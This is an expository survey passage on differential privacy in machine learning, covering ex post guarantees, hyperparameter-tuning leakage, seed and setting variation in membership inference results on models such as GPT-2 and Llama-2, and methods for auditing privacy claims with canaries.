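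Under this definition, the loss of an output is the largest that any pair of neighbouring datasets could give it. With Gaussian noise, the largest loss can come from datasets that the output practically rules out. For example, at y = 0.5, comparing counts of 0 and 1 gives a loss of zero. But if the town has 1,000 residents, the definition also compares counts of 999 and 1,000, which gives a loss of about 250.

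### Ex post guarantees after post-processing

The obvious remedy is to let the loss exceed the stated bound in a small share of runs. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) examines whether such guarantees still hold after someone processes the output. In its formulation, the algorithm returns a privacy bound along with its result. An attacker may process both in any way, but the bound the algorithm stated stays the same.

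They prove that the strict version, which allows no exceptions, has post-processing immunity. For discrete outputs, this follows because each output with a stated bound b is at most e^b times as likely with a person's record as without it. If an attacker merges several such outputs, their probabilities add on both sides of this inequality, so it still holds.

Allowing exceptions breaks this argument. Consider an algorithm with three outputs and a stated bound of ln 2, which allows a ratio of up to 2:

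| Output | Probability with the record | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| A and B merged | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2.04 |

With the record present, only output A breaks the limit, so the bound holds in 99 per cent of runs. Merging A and B under a single label produces an output with a ratio slightly above 2, which occurs in 51 per cent of runs. The bound now fails in all of those runs, although merging outputs cannot reveal anything new about the record. Ordinary DP avoids this problem because its delta depends on how far an output exceeds the limit. At epsilon = ln 2, delta is 0.01 before and after the merger.

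Räisä and his co-authors restore immunity with a version based on Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of a power of the probability ratio. For a chosen number alpha above 1, it requires that

average over runs of e^((alpha − 1) · (loss − stated bound)) ≤ 1.

This version works with Gaussian noise. The team used it to generate synthetic census data, raising epsilon in up to seven steps until a classifier trained on the data was accurate enough on separate private records. They set alpha to 20, so by the inequality the loss exceeds the stated bound by 0.5 or more in at most about 1 in 13,000 runs.

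But the Rényi condition is an average over runs, so the bound stated for one output no longer strictly limits that output's loss. The strict version does, but it excludes Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD depends on. Saeidian and colleagues try another repair for a related measure of leakage. They define the chance of failure as the highest that any post-processing could produce, so post-processing can't weaken the guarantee, but this worst case is often hard to compute.

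An ex post guarantee also doesn't limit how much the algorithm reveals. Suppose an algorithm releases the whole dataset half of the time and nothing otherwise. Räisä and colleagues note that it satisfies even the strict version of the guarantee if it reports a bound of infinity when it releases the data and zero when it doesn't. Both bounds are correct, but people whose data was released learn of the danger too late. The algorithm would not satisfy ordinary DP unless delta were at least one half. A developer can restore a guarantee that holds in advance by capping the bound the algorithm may report, but this again means choosing an epsilon before training.

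### From average harm to the share of bad runs

For harms other than lost privacy, there is a simpler way to get from a guarantee over all runs to the risk of one model. Suppose harm is never negative and averages at most a over the models a training algorithm might produce. Then, by Markov's inequality, at most a fraction a/t of runs can produce a model whose harm exceeds t. If a larger fraction did, those runs alone would push the average above a.

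For example, let harm be the probability that a model gives a dangerous answer to a randomly chosen medical question. If a = 0.0001 and t = 0.01, at most 1 per cent of runs produce a model that answers more than one question in a hundred dangerously. Without further assumptions, the limit cannot be much lower, because just under 1 per cent of runs could have a harm slightly above 0.01 while the rest had none. To guarantee that at most one run in a million exceeds the same threshold, the developer would have to show that the average harm is at most 0.00000001. Evidence that runs differ little would allow a lower limit.

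DP can supply part of such an argument by bounding the average harm that participation adds. If a model's harm to Alice is measured from 0 to 1 and would average 0.0001 over training runs without her record, it averages at most e^epsilon · 0.0001 + delta over runs with it. At epsilon = 1 and a negligible delta, this bound is 0.00027, so at most 2.7 per cent of runs with her record produce a model that harms her by more than 0.01.

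### Choosing among several runs

These figures describe a model from a single run, but developers often train many models and deploy the one that scores best. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful model, 20 independent runs have an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one, and 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance. In the worst case, harmful models score higher than harmless ones, so these are also the chances of deploying a harmful model. When the developer chooses among k runs, the limit of a/t grows to at most k · a/t. It stays at a/t if the choice is unrelated to harm, and falls if the developer screens out harmful models. Choosing a model by how well it fits the training records also adds to the privacy loss.

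Most of this selection happens while developers tune hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that the chosen settings alone can leak information. They tuned a simple classifier on 40 invented data points, then added 8 outliers and tuned it again. The best setting changed, so anyone who saw it could infer whether the data included the outliers. They constructed the example to show this leak, but it is still evidence against the common practice of tuning without DP and applying it only to the final run.

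Making every run private helps, but keeping the best of m runs can still multiply epsilon by m. Suppose an algorithm returns a poor result with probability 3/4 if a certain record is present and 1/4 if it is absent. One run has an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1. The best of ten runs is poor only if all ten are poor, which is 3^10 = 59,049 times as likely with the record as without it, so epsilon grows to about 11.

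The developer can fix this by choosing the number of runs at random. If the best result is poor, an observer cannot tell whether many runs failed or the developer made only one. Suppose the developer stops after each run with probability 1/10, which still gives ten runs on average. The ratio in the example falls from 59,049 to about 7. Papernot and Steinke credit Liu and Talwar with the general result that this rule at most triples epsilon when delta is zero. They lower that factor from three to two by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution.

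The theorem requires every run to be private and the developer to pick settings at random, without using earlier results to choose the next ones. The developer must also account for any private data used for scoring. Papernot and Steinke acknowledge that even a doubled epsilon may be too much for some uses, and suggest that developers could then report epsilon both with and without tuning. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) reports that people often ignore the privacy loss from tuning. It also constructs a case in which the true loss almost reaches the theoretical limit, which shows that the general limit can't be lowered much.

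Making the number of runs random reduces the risk of other harms much less. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful model, the probability that ten runs produce at least one is 9.6 per cent. If the number of runs is random with an average of ten, as in the example, the probability is still 9.2 per cent.

### Outcomes that did not occur

Statisticians have long argued over whether a calculation about one result should average over results that might have occurred but did not. *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) describes an experimenter who tosses a coin to choose between two sources of data, one far more variable than the other. Later writers usually describe the sources as two measuring instruments. The experimenter takes one measurement, knows which instrument produced it, and wants to test whether the true value is zero, with a 5 per cent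 chance of a false alarm.

One test classifies the true value as positive when the measurement exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument used, which gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate with either instrument. A second test detects more true effects on average by setting the threshold at 5 standard deviations for the precise instrument and 1.28 for the imprecise one. Its false-alarm rate is almost zero with the precise instrument and about 10 per cent with the imprecise one, so the overall rate is still about 5 per cent. With this second test, an experimenter who got the imprecise instrument would report a 5 per cent error rate while knowing that the rate for that measurement was about 10 per cent.

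Cox held that someone who wants to learn from the data in hand should use the error rate of the instrument that produced them. Someone who wants a rule with good long-run properties may use the average, though Cox doubted that these particular properties were sensible to want. Mayo (2025), in *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut*, reports that the statistician Erich Lehmann took a similar view, preferring the error rate of the instrument used in science but allowing that average behaviour may be what matters in some cases of acceptance sampling, where an inspector decides whether to accept batches of goods.

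Both aims arise with trained models. A patient has to decide whether to contribute her record before the training run, when all the outcomes are still possible, so she needs the ex ante guarantee. So does a regulator approving a training algorithm that hundreds of hospitals will use. A hospital deciding whether to deploy one finished model is in the position of Cox's experimenter and should use whatever it knows about that model.

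In Cox's example, the experimenter can tell everyone which instrument the coin selected, because that reveals nothing about the quantity being measured. The realised privacy loss, however, depends on the private data, as Bob's case showed. Often only the data holder can safely calculate it, so outsiders may have nothing better than the average.

When a hospital does have test results, it can combine them with the ex ante figure. Suppose at most 1 per cent of runs produce a harmful model, and the hospital's model comes from a single run that nobody selected. The hospital applies a test that catches 90 per cent of harmful models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is harmful is at most about 0.1 per cent if it passes and 15 per cent if it fails. The hospital could not calculate either figure from the test alone, because both depend on how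 often the training algorithm produces harmful models.

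## How much models differ under the same guarantee

A guarantee over all training runs describes each finished model well only if the runs produce similar models. Several teams have measured this similarity by repeating a training procedure and changing one part of it, either the settings, the dataset, or the random seed (the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples). Nearly all of these measurements concern privacy.

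### Same epsilon, different settings

In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models fine-tuned with the same epsilon and delta leak similar amounts of private information. They used DP-SGD and varied the batch size, the number of training steps and the learning rate (the size of each step), recalculating the noise each time to keep epsilon the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90 per cent of the best model's improvement on unseen text, because a model that has barely learned anything leaks nothing.

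In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of 200 invented authors and treated each author's genre as a secret. They asked a model ten times what genre an author writes in, and counted the secret as revealed if any answer contained the right genre. The test used 52 authors whose genre the model reliably revealed after training without DP. Before fine-tuning, the model guessed 13.5 per cent of the genres correctly. At epsilon = 8, some settings produced models that revealed more than 80 per cent of the secrets, while others produced models that revealed little about them. These models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on every record plus three paraphrases of it.

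The other experiments used GPT-2 and 33,508 emails from the Enron Corporation. The secrets were 13 strings, such as a signature with phone numbers. Hu and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that made the model produce each string, then divided the string's length by the prompt's length. A higher ratio means the model has stored more of the string. On the larger GPT-2 model, every secret had a ratio of at most 0.5 before fine-tuning and at least 1.5 after fine-tuning without DP.

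The team also trained each combination of settings with three or four seeds, which lets one compare the two sources of variation. These are standard deviations of the average ratio:

| Model and source of variation | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 2 | Epsilon = 4 | Epsilon = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, settings | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Small GPT-2, seeds | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
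| Large GPT-2, settings | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Large GPT-2, seeds | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Settings mattered about twice as much as seeds in most cases, but no more than seeds for the small model at epsilon = 1. Even half the effect of settings is a lot for someone whose data went into one particular model, though Hu and colleagues describe the effect of seeds as much smaller.

The spread grew with epsilon and model size. It also grew when the team enlarged the set of author profiles with paraphrases. When they instead doubled the set by adding 200 new authors, the spread was smaller than with the original profiles, so repeating the same facts seems to matter more than the amount of data.

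The learning rate had the strongest effect of the three settings, but it is not used to calculate epsilon, because updating the parameters with a noisy gradient is post-processing. A learning rate of zero would leave the model unchanged and leak nothing, yet the calculated epsilon would be the same.

Developers therefore have a reason to choose settings that leak more. Researchers usually recommend larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates because these make a model more accurate at a fixed epsilon. In these experiments, each also increased memorisation. Hu and colleagues suggest rules for choosing settings more carefully. One is to prefer large batches and few steps to small batches and many steps when the total amount of computation is fixed. A selection procedure based on such rules picked models that leaked less than the most accurate ones, and it doesn't require measuring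 leakage.

### Whether epsilon can certify a model

For a simple noisy count, epsilon determines the risk. Adding noise lowers epsilon and reveals less about each person, so a regulator that finds the risk acceptable at epsilon = 1 can also approve any smaller value. Hu and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for DP-SGD. Suppose a regulator tests a model trained at epsilon = 8, finds that it reveals almost nothing, and makes 8 the legal limit. Another developer could meet the limit with a higher learning rate and release a model that reveals most of the secrets in its training data. Even a model trained at epsilon = 4 might leak more than the one the regulator tested.

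Before choosing a limit, the regulator would have to test a wide range of settings or use a theoretical ceiling on the risk. Hu and colleagues note that no such ceiling is generally available for measures like their prompt-length ratio.

Defenders of DP can reply that none of these results contradicts the theorem, since epsilon only sets an upper limit, and that limit is very loose at epsilon = 8. If a model trained without a certain record would reveal an author's genre 13.5 per cent of the time, the guarantee allows that figure to rise to 99.97 per cent once the record is included, so both the models that leak more and those that leak less are within the limit.

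The guarantee also covered single records, while the secrets appeared in many. The genre of a typical author in the test appeared in three to four of the original records, and in about 15 once the paraphrases were added. By group privacy, an epsilon of 8 per record becomes about 120 for such a fact. The Enron strings each appeared in 24 to 925 emails. Hu and colleagues say that the unit matters less in their study because they were measuring variation, not whether a given epsilon protects enough. That is fair, but their results are therefore little evidence of how well DP-SGD hides something that appears only once.

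A strict guarantee for the right unit would reduce the effect that training settings could have. At epsilon = 1 for everything that mentions an author's genre, the 13.5 per cent could rise to at most 37 per cent, whatever the learning rate. With 15 records per author, that would require an epsilon of about 0.07 per record, far below the values that developers of language models use. Epsilon could therefore support certification in principle, but at the values common in practice a regulator would also have to check the settings or test the model.

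### Same person, different datasets

Researchers have usually measured how exposed a record is by drawing many datasets from a large pool, adding the record to half of them, and training a model on each. They then count how often a membership inference attack correctly guesses whether the record was included. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lost in the Averages* that this is the wrong way to measure the risk to one person from one release, because the released model was trained on one particular dataset. A 95-year-old may stand out in one sample of 1,000 people but be one of several in the next, and records that stand out tend to be easier to detect.

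The researchers compared the usual method of evaluating the attack with one that keeps the dataset fixed. In the fixed-dataset method, they trained half of the test models on the actual dataset and half on the same dataset with one person's record swapped for someone else's. Apart from that swap, only the random starting point of training varied. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a model trained with the record above one trained without it, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted a record as high-risk if the score exceeded 0.8.

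One test of Synthpop, a program that learns from real records and generates artificial ones, used 1,000 people from Adult, a standard dataset of census records. The usual method gave a low-risk rating to 94 per cent of the people who were high-risk in the actual dataset. The share wrongly rated low-risk ranged from 67 to 94 per cent across two such programs and two datasets, and was 40 per cent for an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures.

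The threshold makes the failure look larger than the underlying error. A person who scores 0.81 by one method and 0.79 by the other counts as missed. In the Synthpop test the two scores typically differed by about 0.07, though for 15 per cent of people they differed by more than 0.1. The datasets were also small, and Guépin and colleagues suspect that the image classifier did better because an unusual record is more likely to stay unusual in every large sample. If so, the problem may be milder for models trained on much of the web.

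The usual method can also understate the threat from an attacker who knows the dataset. When the team gave an attacker every record except the target's, much as the definition of DP assumes, the average score rose from 0.601 to 0.792 in tests on the actual dataset but showed no such improvement when averaged over datasets. DP itself doesn't have this weakness, because its inequality must hold for every dataset, including the one in which a person stands out most.

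Guépin and colleagues removed the random choice of dataset but had to keep the random starting point, because a success rate requires repeated trials that differ in some way. For one fixed model, an attack on one person's record gives a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Their more specific figure is therefore still a property of a training algorithm applied to a particular dataset. It is the experimental counterpart of per-instance privacy, and it averages over models that the developer could have released but did not.

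### Same data, different seeds

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured what the seed alone can change. Their attack compares how well a model predicts a text with how well other models predict it, some trained with the text and some without. These comparison models make the attack strong, but training them takes a lot of compute. The team trained over 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, the attack did better than guessing but never reached a score of 0.7.

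To isolate the effect of the seed, they trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million parameters on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the order of the texts. They chose a dataset much smaller than usual for a model of this size, which makes the attack more successful. The attack's overall score was almost the same for every copy, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

The verdicts on individual texts were much less stable. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, about 18 per cent of the training texts got verdicts that the team could not distinguish from coin flips. The attack labelled each of these texts "in" for between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies. For about 40 per cent of the training texts, the verdicts for at least 35 copies differed from the majority verdict. Verdicts on texts outside the training data were far steadier, partly because the team used such texts to set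 the attack's threshold.

The order of the training texts probably explains some of this. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were easier to detect, perhaps because the model had partly forgotten the earlier ones. The seed can place a person's text early or late in training, so the person's privacy loss depends on chance, as the theory of ex post loss predicts.

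Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found similar instability in image classifiers (*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, 2026). They ran the same kind of attack in 12 experiments that differed only in their seeds, and listed the training images that each attack exposed at a very low false-positive rate. Any two lists shared about half of their combined entries. Across all 12 experiments, the attack exposed 4,833 images at least once, but only 367 of them (7.6 per cent) every time. An auditor who ran one experiment and protected only the images on its list would leave many others exposed.

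The ranking of images by risk varied less between seeds than the lists of the riskiest images did. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 training images by how strongly the attack flagged them, rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of about 0.83. Of the images that reached the riskiest 1 per cent in some experiments but not in others, about 90 per cent stayed within the riskiest 6 per cent. Most of the disagreement between the lists came from images near the cut-off, and an auditor can reduce it by protecting a larger group than a single experiment identifies.

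Some of the variation comes from the attack rather than the model. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built one attack three times from the same data with different random seeds, then ran all three against the same model. Each version detected many training images that the others missed. Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by using one set of comparison models against all 127 copies, so changes in the attack's verdicts came from the copies.

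### Detecting a text and extracting it

Models can also differ in the kind of leak they allow. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7 per cent. For most of the texts, it was around 10^−44 or lower, which is too low for anyone to ever extract them this way.

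An attacker could thus learn that a text was in the training data even though the model would almost never reproduce it. A test that prompts a model for memorised text, like Google's test of VaultGemma, can miss this kind of leak. For a patient, this leak may be more serious than reproduction of the text, since appearing in a cancer clinic's records already reveals a diagnosis. Failure to extract the text is more reassuring for a novelist worried about copying. The model in this experiment was small and trained on each text only once, and larger models trained on a text many times may well reproduce it.

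### From privacy to safe behaviour

Seeds can also change how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in the 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in use. In one of their examples, the researchers trained models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

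A chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests could vary in the same way, but the privacy experiments and retina models don't let us estimate by how much. To find out, a developer would have to train the chatbot repeatedly and test every copy, with each training run counting as one trial. If ten copies all pass, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 26 per cent of runs produce a failing model. Lowering that figure to 5 per cent would take 59 copies, all passing. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model 59 times. Repeating only the fine-tuning costs much less, but it misses any variation from pretraining.

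A developer that has trained one model and will release it learns more from testing that model than from estimating how models trained with other seeds would behave. Variation between seeds matters more when someone wants to apply a result to a model they have not tested. The result of a safety test on one model may not hold for a retrained version, even if the data and settings are unchanged.

For a regulator that wants to write an epsilon into law, the settings matter most, because Hu and colleagues found that they usually changed leakage more than the seed did. A hospital that wants to know which patients a release would endanger should test on its own dataset, since an average over other datasets can miss almost all of those patients. The seed matters to a newspaper trying to prove that a model learned from one of its articles, because the same test might not have detected the article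 in another model trained on the same data.

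## Testing a privacy claim from a model's outputs

Suppose a developer claims that its training algorithm has an epsilon of 2, and a regulator wants to check. The regulator cannot read epsilon from the weights, but anyone can test a consequence of the claim. If the claim is true and delta is negligible, an attacker's true-positive rate at guessing whether a record was in the training data can be at most e^2, or about 7.4, times the false-positive rate. In a privacy audit, someone runs such an attack and tries to exceed this limit, which would prove the claim false.

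### The audit as a guessing game

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit as a game between two parties. An adversary picks a dataset and designs a canary to plant in it. A challenger trains some models with the canary and some without it, then gives them to the adversary. The adversary guesses which models were trained with the canary, for instance by picking those whose loss on it is below some threshold.

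Solving the differential privacy inequality for epsilon, with TPR and FPR for the adversary's true-positive and false-positive rates, gives

epsilon ≥ ln((TPR − delta) / FPR).

Suppose the challenger trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The adversary guesses "in" for 500 of the models trained with the canary and 10 of those trained without it. With a negligible delta, the formula gives a lower bound on epsilon of ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9. Allowing for chance at 95 per cent confidence, the TPR could be as low as 46.9 per cent and the FPR as high as 1.8 per cent, which lowers the bound to about 3.2 but still refutes a claimed epsilon of 2.

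The number of runs limits the lower bound an audit can place on epsilon. Even if an adversary guesses right for all 2,000 models, the audit cannot rule out an FPR of 0.37 per cent, so the bound cannot exceed about 5.6. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives the same ceiling for 1,000 trials. An algorithm with a claimed epsilon of 8 would therefore pass this audit even if it output its training data in full. To refute that claim, a perfect adversary would need about 11,000 models of each kind.

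### Many training runs

Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea used this game to audit DP-SGD in 2020. They designed canaries that would affect a model strongly, and their method needs only the finished models. Such audits can take a thousand training runs or more. Their results are lower than the proven epsilon, according to Annamalai and colleagues.

There are two possible reasons why the audited epsilon is lower than the proven one. The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every update, but developers usually release only the final version, which may leak less than the proof allows. The attack used in the audit may also be too weak to detect all the leakage. In 2021, Milad Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker every power the proof assumes, including the choice of the whole dataset, and the audited epsilon came close to the proven one. A better proof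 therefore cannot lower epsilon much for an attacker that strong. For attackers who see only the final model, researchers still do not know how much of the gap comes from each cause.

In 2023, Nasr and another group of colleagues reduced the number of training runs needed to two. They treated each step of DP-SGD as a separate trial and tested whether it included an artificial gradient they had designed. Their bounds are also close to the proven epsilon. But the auditor has to modify the training code to insert these gradients, and Annamalai and colleagues warn that such audits can miss many bugs as a result.

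### One run with many canaries

A company that spends months training a large model will not train it a second time for an auditor. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single run instead of many runs. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, and the developer trains one model. The auditor then scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

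If the algorithm is epsilon-DP and delta is zero, each guess is correct with probability at most e^epsilon/(e^epsilon + 1), which is also the limit on the probability that a reply in randomised response is true. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is no more likely to get at least a given number of guesses right than if the guesses were independent trials, each with this probability of success. At epsilon = 1, the limit is 73 per cent, so an auditor who makes thousands of guesses and gets 80 per cent right has refuted the claim that epsilon is 1. Group privacy gives a far weaker bound because it does not use the fact that the auditor flipped a separate coin for each canary.

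The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used 5,000 canaries, inserted artificial gradients for them and watched every update. At a proven epsilon of 8, the audited model classified 76 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 78 per cent for a model trained without the audit. These were the results:

| Proven epsilon | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|
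| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The bounds were looser when the auditor could insert only images and see only the finished model. They became looser still as the team added ordinary training images.

The method can underestimate epsilon even when the true value is known. Steinke and colleagues worked through an idealised case in which the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each canary's status. Its true epsilon is 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001. With 100,000 canaries, the best audit made 1,510 guesses, got 1,439 right and supported a lower bound on epsilon of only 2.68.

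Delta explains part of the loss. With these numbers, the definition allows an algorithm to reveal one canary per run on average, which could mean revealing 20 canaries in one run out of 20 and none in the others. An auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence has to allow for the possibility that the audited run was that one, although nobody expects a real algorithm to behave this way.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, asked what a one-run audit would miss even with the best possible canaries and guesses. They found three causes and proved that there are no others. Each of their examples is an algorithm with no finite epsilon that a one-run audit barely distinguishes from a perfectly private one:

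- An algorithm publishes one record, chosen at random. The auditor learns the status of one canary and nothing about the others, and one correct guess could easily be luck.
- An algorithm publishes the whole dataset in 1 per cent of runs and nothing otherwise. The auditor sees a single run, which is probably one of the harmless ones.
- An algorithm publishes only whether the number of people with a certain disease is odd or even. Someone who knows every other record can work out the last one, but the auditor has randomised many records at once and learns nothing about any of them.

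Keinan and colleagues call the last problem interference and consider it the main obstacle for DP-SGD, which sums the gradients of many examples. Many-run audits avoid interference because they vary only one record. With a suitable pair of datasets and enough runs, their estimates approach the true epsilon of any algorithm.

Newer one-run methods have narrowed the gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin flips as a message sent over a noisy channel and the guesses as the message received. The method is tight for simple algorithms that add Gaussian noise, meaning that the audited epsilon matches the proven one. Annamalai and colleagues report that its best result for DP-SGD is an epsilon of about 4.5, against a proven 8. They add that the method may need millions of canaries to be tight, which could ruin the model. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) models how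 the guesses depend on one another, which extends tight one-run audits to algorithms with more general guarantees, including those with a positive delta.

### Reporting the best of many thresholds

Some published audits report stronger results than their data support. The adversary needs a threshold for guessing "in", and many auditors calculate a bound for every possible threshold and report the highest. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that the highest bound is partly due to chance, so it no longer has the stated confidence.

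An auditor can avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance, or by choosing it on half of the data and calculating the bound on the other half. The auditor can also demand more confidence at each threshold. If the auditor in the example with 2,000 models had compared 20 thresholds chosen beforehand, the auditor could allow each one only a twentieth of the permitted error, and the bound would fall from 3.2 to just under 3.

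When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated earlier results with valid methods, the bounds shrank by 5 to 93 per cent. Uncorrected audits produced bounds above the proven epsilon up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Few people had noticed the error because most audits were so loose that even an inflated bound stayed below the proven epsilon. As audits become tighter, the same error could lead a regulator to accuse a developer whose algorithm is sound.

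The problem also affects one-run audits, where the auditor chooses how many guesses to make. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, acknowledging that this lowers confidence. Their four bounds for CIFAR-10 are therefore probably somewhat too high to claim with 95 per cent confidence.

### Auditing a model that already exists

Outsiders often cannot insert canaries because the developer has finished training before their audit begins. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records known to have been in the training data and records known to have been left out. The records were not assigned to these two groups at random, so the groups may also differ in other ways.

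Suppose the training records are books published before 2020 and the records not used in training are books published after 2023. Anyone can sort most of the books correctly by vocabulary and topic. If an auditor credits these correct guesses to the model, even an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the same output will seem to leak. Statisticians call this confounding, and it is why medical researchers prefer randomised trials to comparing patients who chose a treatment with those who did not.

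Cebere and colleagues correct for it by estimating each record's propensity score, which is the probability that the record belongs to the training group, judged from its content alone. They use the scores in two ways.

One correction treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak. If every score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a record's content can change the odds by a factor of at most 4, which counts as an epsilon of ln 4, or about 1.4. By the composition rule, the content and the model together can leak at most the sum of their epsilons, so an audit that finds a total of 3 supports an epsilon of about 1.6 for the training algorithm. This method is pessimistic because it subtracts the full 1.4 even if most scores are close to 0.5.

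The other correction works record by record. The auditor discards some correct guesses at random, and more of them when a record's content makes the answer easier to guess. In the version used for the experiments, the auditor keeps every correct guess about a record with a score of 0.5, a quarter of those with a score of 0.8, and about 1 in 99 of those with a score of 0.99. If too many correct guesses remain for the claimed guarantee, the auditor can reject the claim.

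The researchers first tested both corrections on a noisy sum with a known guarantee, equivalent to an epsilon of about 2.8 at a delta of 0.00001. As they made the two groups less alike, the uncorrected audit's estimate rose above the true value. The corrected bounds stayed below it, though the pessimistic method's bound soon fell to almost zero.

They also audited a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, using computer-generated passages as the records left out. Cebere and colleagues report their results on the scale of Gaussian differential privacy, a variant of DP. Converted to epsilon at a delta of 0.00001, they are:

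| Passes through the training data | Uncorrected audit | Record-by-record correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 9.1 | 2.8 |

The corrected figures are the lowest from six ways of estimating the propensity scores. The model came without a privacy guarantee, so there is no proven epsilon to compare them with. The rise over time is plausible, since a model memorises more as it repeats the same data. The uncorrected figures are not valid bounds, because the audit also detects differences between real and generated text. The gap between the columns does not measure the effect of those differences, because the corrected figures are deliberately conservative.

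The correction depends on the propensity scores, which nobody can fully verify. The bound can be too high if the auditor overlooks a difference between the groups, and it falls to zero if the groups hardly overlap. Cebere and colleagues examined a pairing from earlier work that used Enron emails as the training records and a collection of spam as the records not used in training. The emails and spam were so easy to tell apart that the corrected bound was zero, regardless of how much the model had leaked. A developer who knows which records the auditor will use as the second group can also spoil the audit by training on close copies of them, because the model will then respond similarly to both groups.

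*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by auditing only the labels, such as whether a person clicked on an advertisement. The method leaves the training data unchanged and uses an earlier version of the model to generate a plausible alternative label for each record. An attacker then tries to tell the real labels from the alternatives. In the paper's experiments, this found about as much memorisation as audits that altered the training data. The method works well because generating a believable label is much easier than generating a believable record of a person. It does not test whether the model reveals the rest of a record.

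### Efficient, end-to-end and tight

Annamalai and colleagues set three aims for a good audit. It should be efficient, needing only one or two training runs. It should be end-to-end, which means that the auditor supplies ordinary inputs, leaves the training code unchanged and looks only at the final output. And it should be tight. The methods compare as follows:

| Audit | Training runs | What the auditor can do | Audited epsilon compared with proven epsilon |
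|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, 2020 | Many | Insert records, see the finished model | Well below |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Many | Choose the dataset, see every update | Close |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | Insert gradients, see every update | Close |
| Steinke and colleagues | 1 | Insert gradients, see every update | 0.7 of 1, up to 3.5 of 8 |
| *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* | 1 | Insert gradients, see every update | About 4.5 of 8 |
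| Cebere and colleagues | 0 | Use known records, see the finished model | 2.8 for GPT-2, with no proven value |

Some methods meet all three aims for simple algorithms, such as adding noise to a count. None of the methods in the 45 papers that Annamalai and colleagues reviewed in early 2025 did so for DP-SGD. One team produced audits that were both tight and end-to-end, but they needed many runs and covered only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

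It is hard to make an audit tight when the auditor sees only the finished model, which gives less information than the proof assumes, or trains only once, which requires many canaries that interfere with each other. Gaps in the theory also make tightness harder to reach. Developers often shuffle their data instead of drawing random batches, and for most versions of shuffling nobody has a tight proof. If the proven epsilon is higher than the true one, even a perfect audit will fall short of the proven value.

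Liu and Xiong report that their one-run audit, which sees only the finished model's outputs, does as well as audits that used thousands of runs. They reduce interference by training the model on specially constructed pairs of unrelated items. This tests the developer's training code, but on a task unlike the one the developer cares about. A second version trains on the real task at the same time, with a small loss of accuracy. Many-run audits that see only finished models are loose for neural networks, so matching them improves efficiency more than tightness.

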